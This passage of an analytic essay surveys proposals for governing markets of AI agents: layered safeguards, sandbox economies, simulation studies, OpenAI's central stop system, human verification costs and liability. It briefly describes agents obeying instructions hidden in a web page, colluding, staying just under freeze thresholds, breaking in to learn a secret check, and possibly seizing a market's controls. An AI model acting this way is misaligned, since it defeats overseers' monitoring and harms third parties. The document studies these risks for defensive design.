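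Eric Drexler, who wrote *Markets and Computation* with Miller, held a similar view in 2019. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Drexler's services stop when they finish their tasks, whereas the agents in a patchwork can hire each other and buy skills they lack, and the group may come to act like a company with its own goals.

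### Sandbox economies

An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes the kind of market they have in mind. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with each other. Such an economy can be intentional, if somebody builds it for a purpose, or emergent, if it grows out of many separate decisions. It can also be impermeable or permeable, depending on how much passes between it and the human economy.

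Agents in a fully impermeable sandbox can't harm anyone outside it, but they can't do anything useful for them either. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore favours a semi-permeable sandbox, in which the operator defines, monitors and can close every channel to the outside. Money is one such channel. Suppose agents trade in credits worth $10 million, and owners can exchange only 1% of them for dollars each day. If the credits become worthless overnight, at most $100,000 can flow out on the first day while people work out what happened. The limit slows the spread of a crash, but the owners still lose what they paid for the credits.

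*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that, without deliberate effort, the agent economy will be emergent and highly permeable. No company can change this alone, because a firm that confines its agents to a sandbox while its rivals' agents trade freely will probably lose business.

### Four layers

The proposal has four layers of defence, because Tomašev and colleagues expect each to fail sometimes.

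The first consists of the market's own rules. Agents pay taxes on harm they do to others, such as filling a shared database with junk. Safety certificates let careful agents charge more to offset their extra costs, which would otherwise put them at a disadvantage. Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, such as a burst of transactions, by first slowing particular agents and, in the worst case, pausing almost everything. Other rules limit how much computing power a group can accumulate.

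The second layer sets standards for each agent. To enter the market, an agent has to resist common attacks, run inside its own sandbox and keep records that people can audit. It also needs a reliable off switch that stops any work it has handed to other agents.

The third layer is monitoring the whole market. Software looks for clusters of agents that work together unusually closely, especially if their abilities jump at the same time. Independent human overseers can investigate and intervene, and testers keep attacking the market to find its weaknesses.

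The fourth is outside regulation, including liability law, compulsory insurance with higher premiums for riskier agents, and international agreements that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents. Governments could license private inspectors who compete to certify agents.

If each of the four layers misses a tenth of dangerous events and the layers fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past them all. But several layers rely on AI judges, monitors or defenders. If these all run on similar models and overlook the same trick, as many as one in ten could get through. Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges' errors are substantially correlated, so the true figure would probably be between the two.

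### One transaction

Suppose a supermarket's agent offers $40 for a report on whether a supplier is solvent.

1. The agent looks up candidates in the market's directory. Each has a cryptographic identity that others can't forge, tied to a verified legal owner. It chooses an analyst agent with signed certificates for past work and safety tests.
2. The analyst has registered as a data analyst, so the market's software lets it look up company filings but not, say, customers' private records. It deposits a $200 bond.
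3. A smart contract, which is a program that pays out automatically when certain conditions hold, takes the $40 and records the limits on the job.
4. The analyst pays another owner's agent $10 to read the filings. A ledger that nobody can alter afterwards records the deal and each agent's main decisions.
5. An AI judge compares the report with the contract and passes it, and the contract pays the analyst.
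6. Two months later the supplier collapses, and the supermarket loses $5,000. Investigators follow the ledger back to the reading agent, which had obeyed instructions hidden in a web page. The bond covers $200. An insurer may pay the other $4,800 and then try to recover it from one of the owners.

The ledger works here, since people might otherwise have missed the connection between the loss and a $10 subcontract. The payment check is much less useful, because an AI judge can tell whether a report covers what the contract required but can't easily tell whether the supplier is solvent without repeating the work. The bond is also small compared with the harm, and it belongs to the analyst, whose only mistake was to trust a certified agent. Requiring a $5,000 bond for a $40 job would keep most small owners out.

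### What the regulator doesn't know

Setting a tax on harm requires knowing how large the harm is. Suppose an action is worth $5 to an agent and does $3 of harm to others. With a $3 tax, the agent still acts, as it should. If the regulator thinks the harm is $6 and sets the tax at that amount, the agent doesn't act and a net gain of $2 is lost. Facts about harm are often as dispersed as the facts Hayek thought a planner could never collect.

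In the paper's example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a fee that rises with the text's similarity to existing entries, so a 95% redundant entry would be expensive. But an agent that independently confirms an earlier finding may write almost the same text, and that confirmation could be very valuable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the fee would need a different measure of value for each kind of problem.

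A regulator still needs to know much less than a planner, because it sets a price for harm and lets agents decide what is worth doing at that price. Lange's planning board worked in much the same way, but it could see a shortage whenever its price was too low. A regulator gets no such signal when a tax on harm is wrong, because the people who suffer the harm don't place bids.

### Rules that agents learn to avoid

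Participants also adapt to whatever the regulator measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a circuit breaker trips at 1,000 transactions a minute, agents can make 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some triggers to be secret and change over time.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests a risk in keeping checks secret, because the agents broke in partly to learn how a supposed hidden check worked. Auditing deals at random might be safer, because the rule can be public and there is no secret to steal if nobody knows in advance which deals the auditor will pick.

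Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, answer the DeepMind proposal with a set of entirely public rules they call a governance graph. The graph lists the states an agent can be in, such as good standing or suspension, what evidence moves it from one to another, and how it can return to good standing. They aim to make obeying the rules each agent's best option whatever its goal. They don't rely on training agents to be good, because an agent may have learned a different goal from the one its developer intended.

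### What researchers have tried

By late 2026, parts of the proposal existed. Developers had standards that let agents find and call each other's tools, and Anthropic had run a small market with real goods. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need developing, and most of the evidence on enforcement comes from simulations.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and could collude by each leaving some goods to the other. One program checked the market's public results for signs of collusion, and another applied the listed penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% with enforced rules. Telling the agents not to collude, without enforcement, did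 not reliably reduce collusion.

This is good evidence that penalties change agents' behaviour when the regulator knows what to look for. But the enforcers and the researchers both judged collusion by public market results, so both might have missed agents that cooperated in less visible ways. A market with two firms and a known form of cheating is also much easier to police than an economy.

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated more of the proposed rules in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. They measured toxicity as the average estimated chance that an accepted deal is harmful. The table shows what happened when they changed one rule at a time in a market of seven agents.

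| Rule | Toxicity, % | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No transaction tax | 29.4 | 136 |
| 30% transaction tax | 31.3 | 72 |
| No audits | 29.9 | 112 |
| Half of deals audited | 30.0 | 107 |
| Freeze agents above 20% toxicity | 33.5 | 38 |
| Freeze agents above 35% toxicity | 30.0 | 109 |
| Freeze agents above 65% toxicity | 32.7 | 147 |

Only the freezing rule helped, and only at one setting. Moving the limit from 65% to 35% reduced toxicity by 2.7 percentage points but also reduced welfare by about a quarter. A stricter limit made both worse.

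The results for taxes and audits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agents followed scripts and didn't respond to costs, so a tax could hardly make them behave better. The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic result, in which charging agents for the harm they did left toxicity at 31.5% and cut welfare from 262 to −68. Under the published formulas, 262 excludes the harm, while −68 includes it twice, because both parties to a deal pay for it in full. Counting it once gives about 97. In a follow-up where the market also adjusted which deals it accepted, toxicity fell by 34%.

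Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules cut welfare by 40% without making the market safer. But the strictly governed market had an additional opportunist and an outright adversary, and each harmful deal did more damage, so keeping toxicity from rising might count as a success. In another scenario, agents that stayed just under the limit avoided being frozen while raising toxicity to 35%. The researchers had written that behaviour into the agents, so the result shows that a fixed limit can be exploited but not that agents would discover how on their own. Vaid's experiments suggest that once one agent did, others could copy it.

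### Who chooses the aims

Market prices reflect what people will pay for, but people still have to decide which goals a market should serve. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes "mission economies", which would reward agents for progress on a public goal such as reducing plastic pollution. Tomašev and colleagues report objections to such missions, including that governments may favour particular industries or protect the environment in ways that hold back poorer countries. They answer that people should choose missions through democratic processes and judge them by outcomes. This is sensible, but it leaves the difficult choice of goals to politics.

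The proposal includes an auction for shared resources, based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which avoids ranking people's aims. Everyone's agent gets the same number of credits to bid with. If one person's agent buys fast computing and another's buys access to a dataset, the result counts as fair as long as neither person would rather have what the other got. Somebody must still decide who receives credits and what is for sale. A stronger agent may also get more for the same credits. If the people with weaker agents don't notice, as in Anthropic's market, the auction could leave nobody envious and still be unfair.

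Another problem is that whoever controls the market's central identity directory and circuit breakers can exclude rivals or switch off the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the agents themselves might take control of them. They say that keeping the market's governors accountable will take both technical and social safeguards, but they don't specify any. Several independent overseers, which they recommend for monitoring the market, might help. Competing private inspectors would help less if the owners they inspect also choose and pay them.

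### Stopping agents from the centre

A company that runs all the agents can stop them directly, which is simpler than designing a market. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that tracks model jobs across its research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as built to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself.

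*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system cuts off a job's access to models. A monitoring model reads other models' reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's number to the control system. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software checks its permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while customer services have separate controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes sandboxes during research and monitoring of models that staff use, so even central command relies on several layers of safeguards.

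A 35-second switch would have been fast enough to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but speed wasn't the main problem, since staff had seen earlier warnings and let the tests continue. A switch also can't remove what agents have already left on other people's computers.

The larger limitation is that OpenAI can cut off only its own jobs, which all request output from its machines. It can't stop a rival's agent or one running on a downloaded model. A market could require every owner to have a switch that cuts off its agents, but an arrangement that stops everything when it fails would do much more harm once hospitals and banks depend on it.

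### Human checking as the scarce resource

Both a market and a central switch need somebody to judge what agents have done. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the need for such judgment will limit the economy more than any shortage of intelligence. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but the cost of checking the work depends on human time. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

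If a market produces a million deals a day that need human approval and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 10,400 people working eight-hour days. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends human approval before agents affect the outside world, but acknowledges that agents could overwhelm the reviewers.

Owners may also prefer not to check their agents' work. Suppose an agent's report is worth $100 to a firm, a reliable human check costs $60, and one unchecked report in 50 does $4,000 of harm to somebody, an average of $80 per report. If the firm has to pay only $500 of each loss, it keeps $90 per report on average by skipping the check, compared with $40 if it checks. After subtracting all the expected harm, an unchecked report is worth only $20, so a firm that had to pay for all the harm would choose to check.

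Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as well, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over their tasks. Similar models share blind spots, so using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

The argument is a theoretical model, and the human time needed for checking doesn't always depend on how much work the agents did. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked 13 million lines, and a person needed to read only the final statement. Where people can build a check like that, human time is no longer the bottleneck. The model fits better where nobody knows how to build such a check, as with the solvency report.

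### Institutions inside a single system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the economists' ideas within one AI system. Chai compares current training to a city with no property rights, where police have to correct every bad act. He would divide a system into five parts, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing power. Clear boundaries between the parts work like property rights, because they show which part caused a failure and make that part bear the consequences. Chai uses Coase's argument to decide how many parts to have, since the overhead of competition between too many would outweigh what it revealed.

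People would still decide what the parts are, set the terms of competition and monitor the result. Chai holds that they can't delegate these jobs to the system. The hope is to penalise, detect and correct bad behaviour, not to make it impossible. But as in Economy of Minds, competition can't penalise cheating if it earns the reward.

### Who answers for harm done together

Markets, insurance and human checking all work better if the law makes somebody pay for harm. The simplest cases involve one company and its own product. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI.

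Liability is harder to assign when agents act for themselves. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who answers to consumers "wide open". In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts say existing law may not cover agents that go rogue, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Congress is drafting bills, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. In December, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps, especially for developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*.

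Much of the difficulty comes from the negligence standard, which makes people pay if they failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether that test is adequate if agents can harm others even when everyone has been careful.

Liability is even harder to establish when the agents have different owners. Suppose ten agents, each with a different owner, each send 30 requests a second to a hospital's booking system that crashes above 250. Together they send 300, and the system crashes. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If any one agent had sent nothing, the other nine would still have crashed the system with 270 requests a second, so each owner can say that its agent made no difference. Courts have made exceptions for cases like this, and some legal systems let a victim recover the full loss from any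 one of several wrongdoers. But the victim must first find the owners and prove that they did something wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm responsible as a single body instead of dividing blame among its employees. But a company has a registered name, assets and directors. Ten agents that happen to use the same booking system have none of these unless the market provides them, for example through its directory and a shared insurance fund.

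Dividing the bill would also bring back Holmström's problem. Suppose each of the ten owners could spend $300 on a precaution that reduces the group's total harm by $1,000. If they share the damages equally, an owner that skips the precaution saves $300 and pays only $100 more in damages. To make the precaution worthwhile for all of them, each must pay the full $1,000 of harm that its own omission adds. When nobody can tell whose omission it was, all ten would have to pay that amount, and somebody other than the victim, such as a regulator, would have to keep the excess. Charging all ten would also require a complete list of the agents involved, which is why so much of the proposal depends on the directory of identities.
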